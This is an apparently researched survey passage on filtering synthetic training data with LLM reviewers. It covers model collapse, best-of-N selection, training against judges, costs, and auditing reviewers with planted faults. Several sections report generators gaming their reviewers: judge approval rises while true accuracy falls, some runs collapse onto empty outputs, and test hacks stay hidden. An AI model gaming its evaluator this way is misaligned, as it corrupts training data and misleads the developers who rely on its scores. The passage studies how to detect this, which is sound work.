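A reviewer's bias can also be a matter of taste. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier proof that repeatedly selecting outputs by one fixed score eventually leaves only those that score highest. In the paper's model, a candidate's chance of being selected from a large pool is proportional to e raised to the power of its score, and the generator then learns to match the selected outputs exactly.

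Suppose two styles of answer are equally good and equally common, but the reviewer scores one of them 0.1 higher. Each round multiplies the ratio between the two styles by e^0.1, or about 1.105. The difference is barely visible after one round, but after 50 rounds the favoured style is 148 times as common.

*Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that the generator still collapses when its data is reviewed, but ends up imitating the reviewer instead of itself. This is worse when the reviewer's knowledge is narrow. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) considers organisations that have little data and select synthetic examples by how well they fit that data. It finds that this selection removes the variety that repeated training needs.

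Fresh real data counteracts both the bias and the narrowing, but a small amount has little effect. In the single-number example, if a tenth of each round's data were real, the estimate would settle at about 10.9 instead of 11. If half were real, it would settle at about 10.4. Keeping the original human data also helps. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* does this by adding each round's examples to all the earlier ones. It also fine-tunes the same base model every time, so errors in one version's weights don't carry over directly to the next. But if no new human data is added, the human share shrinks each round. If a developer starts with 10,000 human examples and adds 10,000 accepted ones per round, the human share falls to 10% after nine rounds.

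Changing the reviewer can also help. Falahati and colleagues proved that if the pipeline switches at random between two scores that favour different outputs, the generator can keep producing both kinds. When each score gives almost no advantage to the outputs favoured by the other, each kind's share approaches the share of selections made with the score that favours it. If the scores overlap somewhat, the shares can shift. When both scores are used equally and the overlap is moderate (0.1 on the paper's scale), each kind's share stays between 44% and 56%.

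The proof requires the two scores to be highest for clearly separate sets of outputs, and outputs for which neither score is highest still disappear. Kohli found that judges' errors coincide closely, so switching to another company's model may change little. Using different criteria or a different source of evidence would be a bigger change than giving the same prompt to a different model.

### Optimising the generator against the verdict

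A developer can also use the reviewer's verdicts to steer the generator directly. The developer may keep the highest-scoring of many candidates, train the generator on the scores with reinforcement learning, or rewrite the generator's prompt until more of its output passes. Each of these methods favors whatever the reviewer approves, including examples it approves by mistake. This is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

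Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, calculate the cost for *best-of-N* selection, in which the pipeline generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Let P be the reviewer's score and G the true quality, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ now stand for the correlation between them. If the two follow a joint normal distribution, then

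G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where Z is the part of the quality that has nothing to do with the score. Choosing the highest P gives no information about Z, which still averages 0. The expected quality of the chosen candidate is therefore ρ times its expected score. A perfect reviewer has ρ = 1, so an imperfect one delivers only the fraction ρ of the possible gain.

Suppose candidates average 60 points in true quality with a standard deviation of 10. The best of 16 would average about 77.7. A reviewer with ρ = 0.5 would get half of that gain, so its picks would average 68.8. To reach 77.7, it would need to choose from about 3,000 candidates instead of 16.

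The result assumes that candidates are independent and that the score is as informative at the top of the range as in the middle. When Reddy M and Karmakar tested it outside this model, the exact figure did not hold. With a reviewer whose correlation was about 0.50, selecting from 4,096 small programs reached only 32% of the quality a perfect reviewer would have reached. LLM judges with a correlation of only about 0.12 reached 74% when choosing from 32 solutions to programming problems. (These percentages compare total quality, not gains, so even random choice would score above zero.) A version of the result based on rank correlation predicted the judges' results much better. In every test, more accurate reviewers benefited more from extra candidates.

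Extra candidates can do harm in practice because the top scores may go to faulty ones, although in the simple model they always help a little. Suppose 1% of candidates contain a fault that earns a perfect score from the reviewer. A batch of 4 has a 4% chance of including such a candidate, a batch of 100 has a 63% chance, and a batch of 500 almost always includes one. In one of Reddy M and Karmakar's program-writing tests, true quality rose until the reviewer was choosing from about 512 candidates, then fell nearly back to the level of a random choice. In a larger test, true quality levelled off instead of falling.

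*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on the scores, true quality has at most one turning point as N grows, so a developer who can measure true quality on a sample can look for the peak and stop there.

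Ordinary sampling can produce wrong answers that the reviewer rates highly, even when the generator isn't asked to deceive. Reddy M and Karmakar had Claude Haiku 4.5 write solutions to programming problems and had the same model score them without running them. They then looked among 32 ordinary solutions per problem for the one the judge overrated most. On 13% of the problems where the solutions differed in quality, at least one solution scored 0.8 or more with the judge but passed at most a fifth of the tests. When they instead asked a model to write deceptive code, most of it was correct. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was more reliable as the number of candidates grew.

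### Training on the reviewer's approval

Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on the reviewer, because it trains the generator to produce more of what the reviewer approves. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, with a fixed LLM judge providing the reward. The judge saw each problem and solution but no reference answer. None of the 12 combinations of generator and judge gained more than 4 points of accuracy on held-out problems, but the judges accepted more of the answers to those problems in every combination where Wang recorded acceptance. With the smaller generator and a 3-billion-parameter judge, for example, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

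To check that the training method could work, Wang repeated it with rewards based on correct answers. The larger generator gained 5.4 points, so the judge had caused that model's lack of progress. The smaller generator still showed no clear gain.

The judges' false accept rates changed during training. On the smaller generator's answers, the rate rose from 45% to 99% for a 1.5-billion-parameter judge and from 16% to 47% for a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family. If the generator's accuracy stayed at one third and the larger judge kept accepting 80% of the right answers, the share of wrong answers in the accepted set would rise from 29% to 54%. A developer who measured the judge only before training would expect 29%.

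The wrong answers were often fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, a model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. Judges from different model families differed widely in how much they were fooled, even though all had 7 to 8 billion parameters, so size alone did not explain how well a judge resisted. These models are small by current standards, and a frontier reviewer would catch a mistake like this far more often.

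Other generators have stopped attempting the task, like the one mentioned earlier that produced almost nothing but a stock phrase. Gupta and Joshi describe another set of ten runs, on mathematics problems with a yes-or-no judge, in which five collapsed within about 170 training steps, mostly onto empty outputs. In a data pipeline, format checks would catch an empty answer but not the wrong sum.

Updating the reviewer during training can slow this process. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a generator against a fixed scoring model, and the share of its programs that worked fell by 90% while the scores rose. In another run, they kept retraining the scoring model on the results of executing about 10% of the programs. That generator ended with about six times the true reward of the first. It also did better than one whose scoring model learned from an LLM judge's verdicts, so the benefit came from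 the execution results, not just the updates.

Occasional use of a trusted checker may not be enough. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, where training had plateaued with a faulty checker, using a correct one on every tenth step reduced the problem to a delay. Preventing a full collapse required a correct checker on every second step, and even then the generator kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded.

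To detect the problem, a developer needs a held-out check that never affects the generator's training or the choice of examples. Wang's experiment used a set of problems with known answers, and accuracy on them stayed flat or fell while the judge's approval rose. If the developer repeatedly adjusts the pipeline to improve the held-out score, that score becomes a target too. A second LLM judge is a risky choice of held-out check. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which training against a judge that reasons before its verdict produced outputs that also fooled the judge used for the final evaluation. Execution checks, reference answers and human experts are safer because they are less likely to share the reviewer's mistakes.

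## Is review worth its cost?

If g is the cost of generating one candidate and r is the cost of reviewing it, the developer pays g + r for every candidate, including those the reviewer rejects. Only a share (1 − p)φ of the candidates are both good and accepted. Each good accepted example therefore costs

(g + r) / ((1 − p)φ)

Suppose a cheap generator costs 0.2 cents per candidate and a review costs 1 cent. With the error rates from the first worked example (p = 0.30, φ = 0.90), a good accepted example costs 1.2/0.63, or about 1.9 cents. The developer could instead have a strong model write everything and skip the review. If that model costs 2 cents per candidate and gets 10% of them wrong, a good example costs 2/0.90, or about 2.2 cents. Review therefore saves about 14% in this case, with a similar share of wrong examples in the final dataset (8.7% with review, 10% without).

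The saving depends heavily on the price of review, which makes up five sixths of the bill. It would disappear if a review cost 1.2 cents. Halving the price of review would lower the cost of a good example by 42%, compared with only 8% for halving the price of the generator. A cheaper generator can raise the cost of a good example if it makes more errors. A free generator that got 60% of its candidates wrong would bring that cost to 1/0.36, or 2.8 cents, because the developer would pay for more reviews per good example.

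*Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) argues that using an expensive model lowered the overall cost of its pipeline because there were fewer discards. The pipeline translates written reasoning into formal logic that software can check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated 68.9% of 103 sample traces perfectly, more than either of two open-weight models. The pipeline used the cheaper DeepSeek-R1 for the reasoning itself, which is long.

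There is no general rule for dividing a budget between writing and checking. According to *NOVA*, such a rule would have to account for how much extra computation improves the checker's accuracy and how much a check costs in the given field. When checking costs far more than writing, the number of checks the developer can afford limits output.

### An itemised bill

In *SLS-BENCH*, Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl (2026) report spending about $257 on writing 90 test tasks and about $519 on checking them. In each task, an agent has to summarise the logs of a failed computer system. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote a structured description of each failure, a program that produces the logs, and a reference summary. The same model then checked each part and sent it back for revision if it found a fault.

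A check cost about 9 cents and a draft about 22, but checking cost more in total because the pipeline made about five checks for every draft. The pipeline accepted a part only after it had passed ten checks in a row. The team had found that parts accepted after one pass often failed later checks, usually because of real faults. About 72% of the checking cost came from the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before its verdicts.

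This pipeline produced a benchmark of only 90 items, all of which should be right. Ten passes would be hard to justify for training data. In the invented case above, a second pass by an equally accurate reviewer would reduce the share of wrong examples from 8.7% to 2.1% but raise the cost of a good example from 1.9 to 3.3 cents. These figures assume independent errors, so a second pass by the same model would help less.

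Iakovlev and colleagues also found that weaker generators often struggled to act on a stronger reviewer's feedback, which led to long or failed runs. A cheap generator may therefore save less in a pipeline that repairs rejected candidates than in one that discards them.

Organising the checks better can help more than adding more of them. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes synthetic websites for training web agents, on which some tasks are impossible. With a single LLM checker, 70.4% of the tasks were feasible. A system that directed its checks at the most likely kinds of fault raised this to 87.4% with nearly the same number of tokens. Asking several independent checkers the same question used the most tokens of all the methods.

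### Cheap and expensive generators on the same budget

*Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known case for generating training data with smaller models. The computation needed to write a token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so one solution from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 takes about as much computation as three from the 9-billion version. The team gave both models the same amount of computation on MATH, a set of competition problems, and kept the solutions with the right final answer.

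At the lower of two budgets, the small model solved 11% more of the problems at least once and produced 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem than the large model. It also reached the right answer by wrong reasoning 7% more often. The team rated only 50 solutions from each model by hand, so this difference amounts to a few solutions at most, but an automatic rating of 500 solutions showed the same trend.

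Students trained on the small model's data did better, with relative gains of 2–6% on MATH across three students and two budgets. Even the 27-billion-parameter model learned more from the 9-billion-parameter model's solutions than from its own. The extra faulty reasoning in the data did not make the students' own reasoning noticeably worse. But when the team took only one solution per problem from each model, the small model's data was worse, so its advantage came from having more solutions.

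The filter in these experiments compared final answers with known ones, which takes almost no compute. A model reviewer would need more compute for the small model's data than for the large model's, because it would have three times as many solutions to read. Suppose the small model writes 30 solutions at 1 unit of compute each and the large one writes 10 at 3 units each, so both use 30 units for writing. If each review takes 1 unit, the total is 60 units for the small model and 40 for the large one.

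Bansal and colleagues also tried filtering with an LLM judge instead of known answers. To keep the costs comparable, Google's cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the small model's solutions and the more expensive Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the large one's. Judging reduced the share of wrong answers from over 65% to about 25% for both, and the large model's data then produced slightly better students. In a second comparison, Flash and Pro generated the solutions, and Flash's data still produced better students. At the prices of the time, one solution from Pro cost as much as 35 from Flash.

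These models are old, and later results are mixed. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents on data from two open-weight models, GLM-4.5-Air and the much larger GLM-4.6. With small and medium amounts of data, the agents did equally well with either model. With more data, agents trained on GLM-4.5-Air's output stopped improving, while those trained on GLM-4.6's output kept improving. The weaker generator may therefore be the better choice only on a limited budget.

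In *ChartVerse* (2026), a student trained on 100,000 answers about charts from a 235-billion-parameter model did better than one trained on 600,000 from a 30-billion-parameter model. The larger model uses at least seven times as many parameters per token, so its smaller dataset probably cost more to generate. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) found a wider gap when models had to prove that programs are correct. A student trained on Claude Sonnet 4.5's output solved 39% of the test tasks within 100 attempts, compared with 15% for one trained on output from OpenAI's lightweight o4-mini. Neither comparison held cost equal, but a gap as wide as the second would be hard to close by generating more data with the weaker model.

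A newer model isn't necessarily a better generator. According to *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro completed fewer tasks than the older Gemini 3 Pro on four of six websites. On a map site, it completed 45.4% of tasks, compared with 78.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. A small trial on the intended task is a safer way to choose a generator than price or release date.

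With a good enough filter, a weak generator's data can be as useful as true labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) trained a filter to predict when a weak model's labels in strategy games could be trusted. In 8 of 12 comparisons, students trained on the labels it kept did better than students trained on the same number of true labels. The filter also needed labelled examples, which adds to its cost.

### Does training on reviewed data give better results?

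AlpaGasus found that training on a small filtered dataset worked better than training on the full one, which encouraged developers to assume that filtering helps. More recent experiments have had less consistent results.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tested answer filters on mathematics, programming and science questions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 63,200 answers for each test. They applied a filter, sampled 31,600 of the answers it kept, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on them. They compared this student with one trained on a random half and one trained on all 63,200. In every subject, the student trained on all the answers did about as well as the one trained with the best filter, so they used no answer filter in their final dataset of 1.2 million examples.

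In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work through a command line. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max wrote the tasks, tests and solutions, and the filter kept a solution only if it passed every test. Some tasks involved a single software project, and the harder ones required the agent to read a second project and adapt code from it. The student was a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

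*Dockerless* (2026) covers coding agents that had no working copy of the software during their training runs, so they could not test their changes. A model reviewer ranked the runs, and the student trained on the top quarter.

The table gives the students' average benchmark scores, with the number of training examples in brackets. The benchmarks differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

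| Dataset | Unfiltered | Random sample | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guha and colleagues, mathematics, checked by a GPT model | 41.9 (63,200) | 41.6 (31,600) | 40.0 (31,600) |
| Wu and colleagues, one project | 56.0 (35,100) | – | 56.4 (25,400) |
| Wu and colleagues, two projects | 53.2 (7,100) | – | 55.4 (3,500) |
| *Dockerless*, SWE-bench Verified | 58.8 (16,000) | 58.2 (4,000) | 60.6 (4,000) |

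In the first row, checking by a GPT model did worse than choosing at random. In the last row, filtering clearly helped, and the student did about as well as one trained on runs with working software (60.0). Training on all 16,000 unfiltered runs did not improve the model's score. The filter's advantage over a random sample was slightly larger on a second benchmark covering several programming languages (47.7 against 44.3).

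The two *Terminal-Universe* results are harder to interpret. Chance could explain the 2.2-point gain on the harder tasks, which is about 1.5 times its standard error, calculated from the spread over six test runs.

### SERA's soft verification

Shen and colleagues tested a check that needs no tests and no reviewer's judgment. GLM-4.5-Air first received a vague instruction to fix a certain type of bug, starting from a randomly chosen function, and changed the code. It then wrote a description of the change. In a fresh attempt, it tried to reproduce the change from the description alone. If P₁ is the set of lines changed in the first attempt and P₂ the set changed in the second, the score is

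overlap = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

For example, if the first attempt changed 20 lines and the second made 15 of the same changes, the overlap is 0.75. The team calls this *soft verification*. It works on any software, including projects without tests.

They trained students on examples selected with thresholds from 0 (no check) to 1 (the second attempt must contain every changed line). With up to 7,400 training examples, students scored similarly on SWE-bench Verified at all thresholds. They concluded that good coding data doesn't require verification, and trained their main model on unverified examples. They estimate that their method matches the performance of SWE-smith, an earlier pipeline that relies on unit tests, at 1/57 of the cost. That figure also reflects differences in data quality and in the price of the generator.

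The evidence for this conclusion is limited. The statistical test for a difference between thresholds gave p = 0.066, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, with only three training runs per condition. No one checked whether the first change was right, and a high overlap shows only that the model could repeat its change, good or bad, from a description. The experiment therefore compares a weak check with no check, and it provides little evidence about a reviewer that looks for faults. Shen and colleagues expect that verification may become necessary once a student has learned the skills that unverified examples can teach.

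### Why the results differ

The benefit of filtering depends first on how many mistakes the generator makes. In *Terminal-Universe*, Qwen3.7-Max solved 72.3% of the single-project tasks on its first attempt but 49.2% of the two-project tasks, so the filter had more to remove from the harder set. The agents in *Dockerless* could not test their work and presumably made more mistakes than agents that could.

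An earlier check can also leave the reviewer little to find. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) looked for broken rules in agent runs that had already succeeded at their task. In simulated airline customer service, 95–99% of the successful runs broke no rule, but on another benchmark, 71 of 570 (about 12%) broke at least one. Before adding a review stage, a developer could inspect a sample of what the existing checks let through.

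False rejects also reduce the benefit of filtering. *Terminal-World* (2026) examined 300 agent runs that had failed their tests, and a majority of four model judges considered the task complete in about 68% of them. The true share may be lower because model judges tend to be lenient, but Gureja and colleagues' human check of failed programs also suggested that tests reject some correct work.

Models can learn even from incorrect solutions. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on model-written solutions that all reached the wrong final answer. On competition mathematics, these models did better than those trained on correct solutions written by people. The team suggests this is because model-written text is closer to what the small models would write themselves, and because many of the wrong solutions contain mostly valid steps.

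Correct solutions were still much better on a harder task. In Countdown, the number game described earlier, the three students solved almost none of the puzzles before training, 16–21% after training on wrong solutions, and 34–38% after training on correct ones. So although wrong examples can be useful, correctness still matters, especially when the student has to learn a new skill.

Dataset size also complicates the comparisons. A filter removes examples, so comparing the filtered set with the full one mixes the effect of quality with the effect of quantity. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) reports a related case. Adding model-written questions to a dataset seemed to help, but collecting more answers to the original questions worked better when the total number of examples was held equal.

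Another result in *Terminal-Universe* allows a rough correction for size. An unfiltered set of 17,600 single-project examples scored 53.2, and doubling it to 35,100 raised the score to 56.0. If scores rise steadily with each doubling, an unfiltered set of 25,400 would score about 54.7. The filtered set of that size scored 56.4, so filtering may have added nearly 2 points that the table doesn't show. Size can't explain the result in *OpenThoughts*, because the random half did as well as the full set and better than the half that the GPT model approved. The GPT model may have rejected correct answers to hard questions, as other reviewers did.

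Choosing the questions helped more than checking the answers. Guha and colleagues raised scores by 4–6% over random selection by keeping the questions that a model rated most difficult or answered at greatest length. Their final pipeline collects 16 answers per question, so judging each question once also takes much less compute than reviewing every answer. *SWE-Master* (2026) started from correct coding runs and removed problems that the generator always solved, and its student's score rose from 54.2 to 57.8.

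Random variation can hide a modest benefit. Across 78 conditions, Shen and colleagues found that scores from repeated runs typically had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. With three runs per condition, the difference between two conditions' average scores would have a standard error of about 1 point. An experiment of that size would usually fail to detect a filter that improved scores by 1 point, and detecting it would take many more runs.

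Some harm doesn't appear on a general benchmark. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) tested two filters for mathematical reasoning. One removed examples in which the generation process had failed, and increased the number of very good solutions. The other removed examples in which the generator had needed too many hints, and mainly made the student more likely to finish its answer instead of continuing indefinitely. A benchmark that measured only one of these behaviours would not have shown the other filter's effect.

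The cheating in *Countdown-Code*, which stayed hidden until reinforcement learning began, is a more serious example. Finding no difference on a benchmark is therefore good evidence about the skills it tests but weak evidence about everything else. A developer who reviews data to keep out rare but serious faults should test for those faults directly.

### Savings in training

Filtering can also save money by making the dataset smaller, because developers often train on the same data many times. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) compares its method with a simpler one that produces five times as much data for the same generation budget. It argues that the larger dataset would probably cost more once training is included.

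*Learning from Contrasts* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses an advanced model to analyse many attempts at each problem, then condenses the results into 30,000 examples. Comparable methods use about 590,000. The paper reports that this cut fine-tuning from 192 GPU hours to 10, and that the savings covered the extra generation cost once two models had been fine-tuned.

Ordinary review removes a much smaller share of the data. In the invented case, reviewing 1,000 candidates costs $10 and removes 310, so the savings in training would cover the review only if training on one example cost more than 3.2 cents in total. At 192 GPU hours for 590,000 examples and about $2 per GPU hour, the rate implied by SERA's budget, training on one example costs about 0.07 cents. The developer would have to train nearly 50 models on the smaller dataset to recover the cost of review, so at these prices review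 is worth its cost only if it produces better students.

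## How can a reviewer be tested and strengthened before data are merged?

To predict the quality of an accepted set, a developer needs to know φ, the share of good candidates the reviewer accepts, and ψ, the reviewer's false accept rate. The developer can measure these only by comparing the reviewer's verdicts with labels from a more reliable source. For most text that source is human experts, whose time is expensive, so it matters which examples they label and how many.

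### Auditing accepted and rejected examples

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) both use the basic method, in which experts label a set of examples that the reviewer has also judged. The share of good examples that the reviewer accepted gives φ, and the share of faulty examples that it accepted gives ψ. This works directly if the set is a random sample of all candidates.

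A developer who has already run the reviewer can sample the accepted and rejected candidates separately. Suppose the reviewer accepted 69,000 of 100,000 candidates. Experts label 300 random examples from each group and find 26 faulty ones among the accepted and 68 good ones among the rejected. Scaling each sample up to the size of its group gives these estimates:

| | Good | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
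| Accepted (69,000) | 63,020 | 5,980 |
| Rejected (31,000) | 7,027 | 23,973 |

So φ is 63,020/70,047, or about 0.90, and ψ is 5,980/29,953, or about 0.20. Computing them from the 600 labels without scaling would give 0.80 and 0.10, because the experts examined a larger share of the rejected group.

If φ and ψ stay the same for later batches, the developer can estimate the generator's accuracy from the yield alone. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula:

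1 − p = (yield − ψ) / (φ − ψ)

Here the estimate is (0.69 − 0.20)/0.70, or 70%. It becomes unreliable when φ and ψ are close together. An error of one percentage point in the yield shifts the estimate by 1.4 points when the gap is 0.70, but by 10 points when the gap is 0.10.

A set of accepted examples can contain many faults even if an audit of a sample finds none. If a share x of the accepted examples is faulty, a random sample of 300 contains no faults with probability (1 − x)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when x is about 1%. So if an audit of 300 examples finds no faults, the upper limit on the fault rate, at 95% confidence, is about 1%, or 1,000 faults in a set of 100,000. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately this limit. The hacks in *Countdown-Code* made up 1.2% of the accepted solutions. A random sample of 50 would have missed all of them 55% of the time, and a sample of 300 would have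 missed them 3% of the time.

Checking by category takes more labels. If the 300 examples cover ten categories equally, each category has 30, and even if all 30 are clean, the category could still be nearly 10% faulty. It makes sense to concentrate labels on the categories where reviewers tend to fail, such as hard problems and claims without a source, and then weight the results by each category's share of the data.

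As in the earlier tests on mathematics, a judge's error rates can differ between the agents it assesses. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges that assessed web agents. The judges accepted 84–88% of the successful runs in the shortest third but only 18–48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause of this difference, but a developer who measured φ on an agent with short runs would badly overestimate φ for an agent with long runs.

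Ameur and colleagues recommend that experts label a random part of each new agent's own output. In a simulation with 48 categories of run, they first estimated success rates using each category's error rates from other runs. These estimates were off by an average of 18.8 points with 600 labels and 7.7 points with 4,800, because many categories had too few labels. Auditing a random 12% of the new agent's runs kept the error at about 2 points. They also found that an auditor shouldn't keep checking the result and stop when it looks good. When they recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every run, the true value fell inside every interval in only 53.5% of trials.

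*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) reads too much into an audit of its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge assessed 292 attempts to reconcile conflicting edits to a program. According to human labels, it accepted none of the 111 faulty attempts and rejected 64 of the 181 good ones. This is weak support for the paper's conclusion that the judge's acceptances can be trusted. With so few faulty attempts, the false accept rate could be as high as 2.7%. The labelled attempts also came from existing merge tools, whereas the judge was meant to assess attempts by language models. In a separate sample of 20, a variant of the judge accepted two of the four faulty attempts.

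### Planted faults

When a generator is good, even a large random sample contains few faulty examples, so ψ remains uncertain. A tester can create more by changing one thing in a known good candidate to make it wrong, then check whether the reviewer rejects it.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, provides a good model for such a test. The candidates were records of AI agents looking up results and placing orders in a simulated hospital system. Ghafouri collected 193 runs that had passed two automatic checks, then made 416 copies with one error each, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory test. Six open-weight models judged the originals and the copies separately. Each judge's score was

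share of faulty copies rejected − share of originals rejected

which equals φ − ψ. A judge that rejects everything scores zero, although it catches every planted fault. Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as reordering the fields of a request, to check that the judges reacted to the errors and not to the editing.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues had three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each write about 8,000 question-answer training pairs from 1,500 passages of contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia. They planted four kinds of fault in about a fifth of the pairs: contradictions of the source, facts added from the model's memory, drift into another field, and poor instructions. A Qwen judge then applied two filters. One checked each claim against the exact source passage, and the other rated quality without seeing the source.

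The 14-billion-parameter judge caught 67.0% of the planted faults in the smallest generator's data, 81.2% in the middle one's and 89.3% in the largest one's. A 35-billion-parameter judge, tested this way only on the smallest generator's data, caught 69.0%, only slightly more. With the two larger generators, the judges caught 82–90% of contradictions and changes of field, but only 28–42% of the faults in instructions. For the smallest generator, the breakdown by type of fault gives rates of only 17–37% for every type. This is inconsistent with the overall figures, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

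The 14-billion-parameter judge also rejected 29–40% of the pairs without a planted fault. Nobody had verified those pairs and some were probably faulty, so the figure can't serve as a false reject rate. Starting from verified originals, as Ghafouri did, avoids this problem.

The pipeline then tried to recover the rejected pairs with new settings, prompts or rewrites, much as CuratorKIT does. This raised accepted pairs from 14,047 to 19,940. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter student on about 3,000 pairs from each condition and tested it on 1,400 new instructions. The scores in the table are Rouge-L, which measures how closely the wording follows a reference answer.

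| Generator | Accepted, filters only | Accepted, with recovery | Student score, unfiltered | Student score, filtered | Student score, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 4,525 | 5,594 | 0.523 | 0.539 | 0.538 |
| 4B | 4,873 | 7,232 | 0.558 | 0.561 | 0.560 |
| 8B | 4,649 | 7,114 | 0.573 | 0.576 | 0.559 |

Switching from the smallest to the largest generator improved the unfiltered score by 0.05, about three times the gain from filtering the smallest generator's data. For the larger generators, the effect of filtering was small enough to be noise. Recovery didn't raise this score, but the students trained on similar numbers of examples, so the test doesn't show whether the extra data would have helped.

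Bhattacharjee and colleagues also report that recovery caught far more planted faults than simply generating a new answer after each rejection, which caught 40–54%. However, rejections seem to have been counted at different stages for the two methods. For the 4-billion-parameter generator with recovery, the rejection rates for planted and other pairs combine to about 42%, the share rejected before recovery. Only 14% were still rejected afterwards. The rates for simple retrying combine to 26%, the share rejected at the end. With recovery, a fault therefore seems to count as caught even if the pipeline later accepted a repaired version, and the study doesn't show how many repaired pairs were still faulty.

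### Why planted faults can be easier to catch

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, compared planted and natural errors in the same system. GPT-5.1 answered questions by querying databases, and the system used a confidence score to decide which answers to withhold. The team planted eight kinds of error in correct answers. The system withheld every answer with an error that software could detect, such as a query to a table that doesn't exist, and 70–90% of those with errors that required a model's judgment. But it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that GPT-5.1 had produced itself, and 35.7% of the correct ones. It therefore released similar shares of correct answers (φ = 0.64) and wrong ones (ψ = 0.56), so the score barely separated the two.

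A planted fault is usually a single change to an otherwise sound answer, so it may clash with the text around it, whereas a natural fault often runs through the whole answer. Venkat and Anjali give the example of a question about how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. A sensible query counts the rows whose location column names the state and returns 2, and nothing in the query or the answer looks wrong. The right answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago.

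Testers also tend to plant faults they can name. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), most of the models' bugs were faulty conditions or boundary errors, while 28.3% of real students' programs had bugs that fitted no single category. Human raters found the models' bugs more plausible than the students'. This is only an analogy, because students' mistakes differ from a generator's.

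Some planted faults are hard to catch. In *EngTrace* (2025), researchers misstated a rule or formula in 60 engineering solutions without changing any number, and each of four LLM judges marked at most about a third of these as errors. A planted-fault test is most useful when the reviewer fails it, because a failure exposes a definite weakness. The tester can make a pass more meaningful by copying faults that the expert audit found in real candidates.

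### Agreement between judges

Some teams test a reviewer by comparing it with a second model. *From Procedures to Permissions* compared its judge, GLM-5.2, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 100 random runs from its dataset on how agents delegate work. The two models gave the same overall verdict on 91 runs, though with a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 84% to 95%. The comparison included no human labels, and GLM-5.2 had also generated the runs.

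The judges disagreed on nine runs, and one of them must be wrong each time, so their average accuracy on the sample is at most 95.5%. Their agreement on the other 91 runs doesn't set a lower limit on accuracy, because both judges could be wrong about any of them, and models from different companies make many of the same errors. Ameur and colleagues explain that two judges' accuracy generally can't be determined from their verdicts without true labels. With three judges it can, but only if their errors are independent.

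Two versions of a reviewer can also agree on most labels while one is much more lenient. Venkat and Anjali had a model label the same answers twice, with two versions of its instructions. The labels matched on 90.8% of the answers, but 114 answers changed from wrong to right and only 18 from right to wrong. GPT-5.1's estimated accuracy rose from 72.9% to 82.6%, partly because the two versions also excluded different answers as unclear.

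*From Procedures to Permissions* has better evidence that its judge was useful. On a benchmark for managing other agents, a student trained on the runs the judge accepted scored 44.6, compared with 32.8 for one trained on a random selection and 30.8 before training. Training on the random selection even made the student less precise about which files other agents could access. The experiment shows that the judge's choices improved the student, but it doesn't measure the judge's error rates.

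### Giving the reviewer better evidence

Ghafouri's tests with planted faults show how much a reviewer's performance depends on the information it sees. The table gives φ − ψ, averaged over the six judges, and the share of correct runs they rejected. Each row adds to the information the judges saw in the row above.

| What the judge sees | Errors that leave the final answer unchanged | Errors that change the final answer | Correct runs rejected |
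|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Data returned by the patient records | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Agent's own reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

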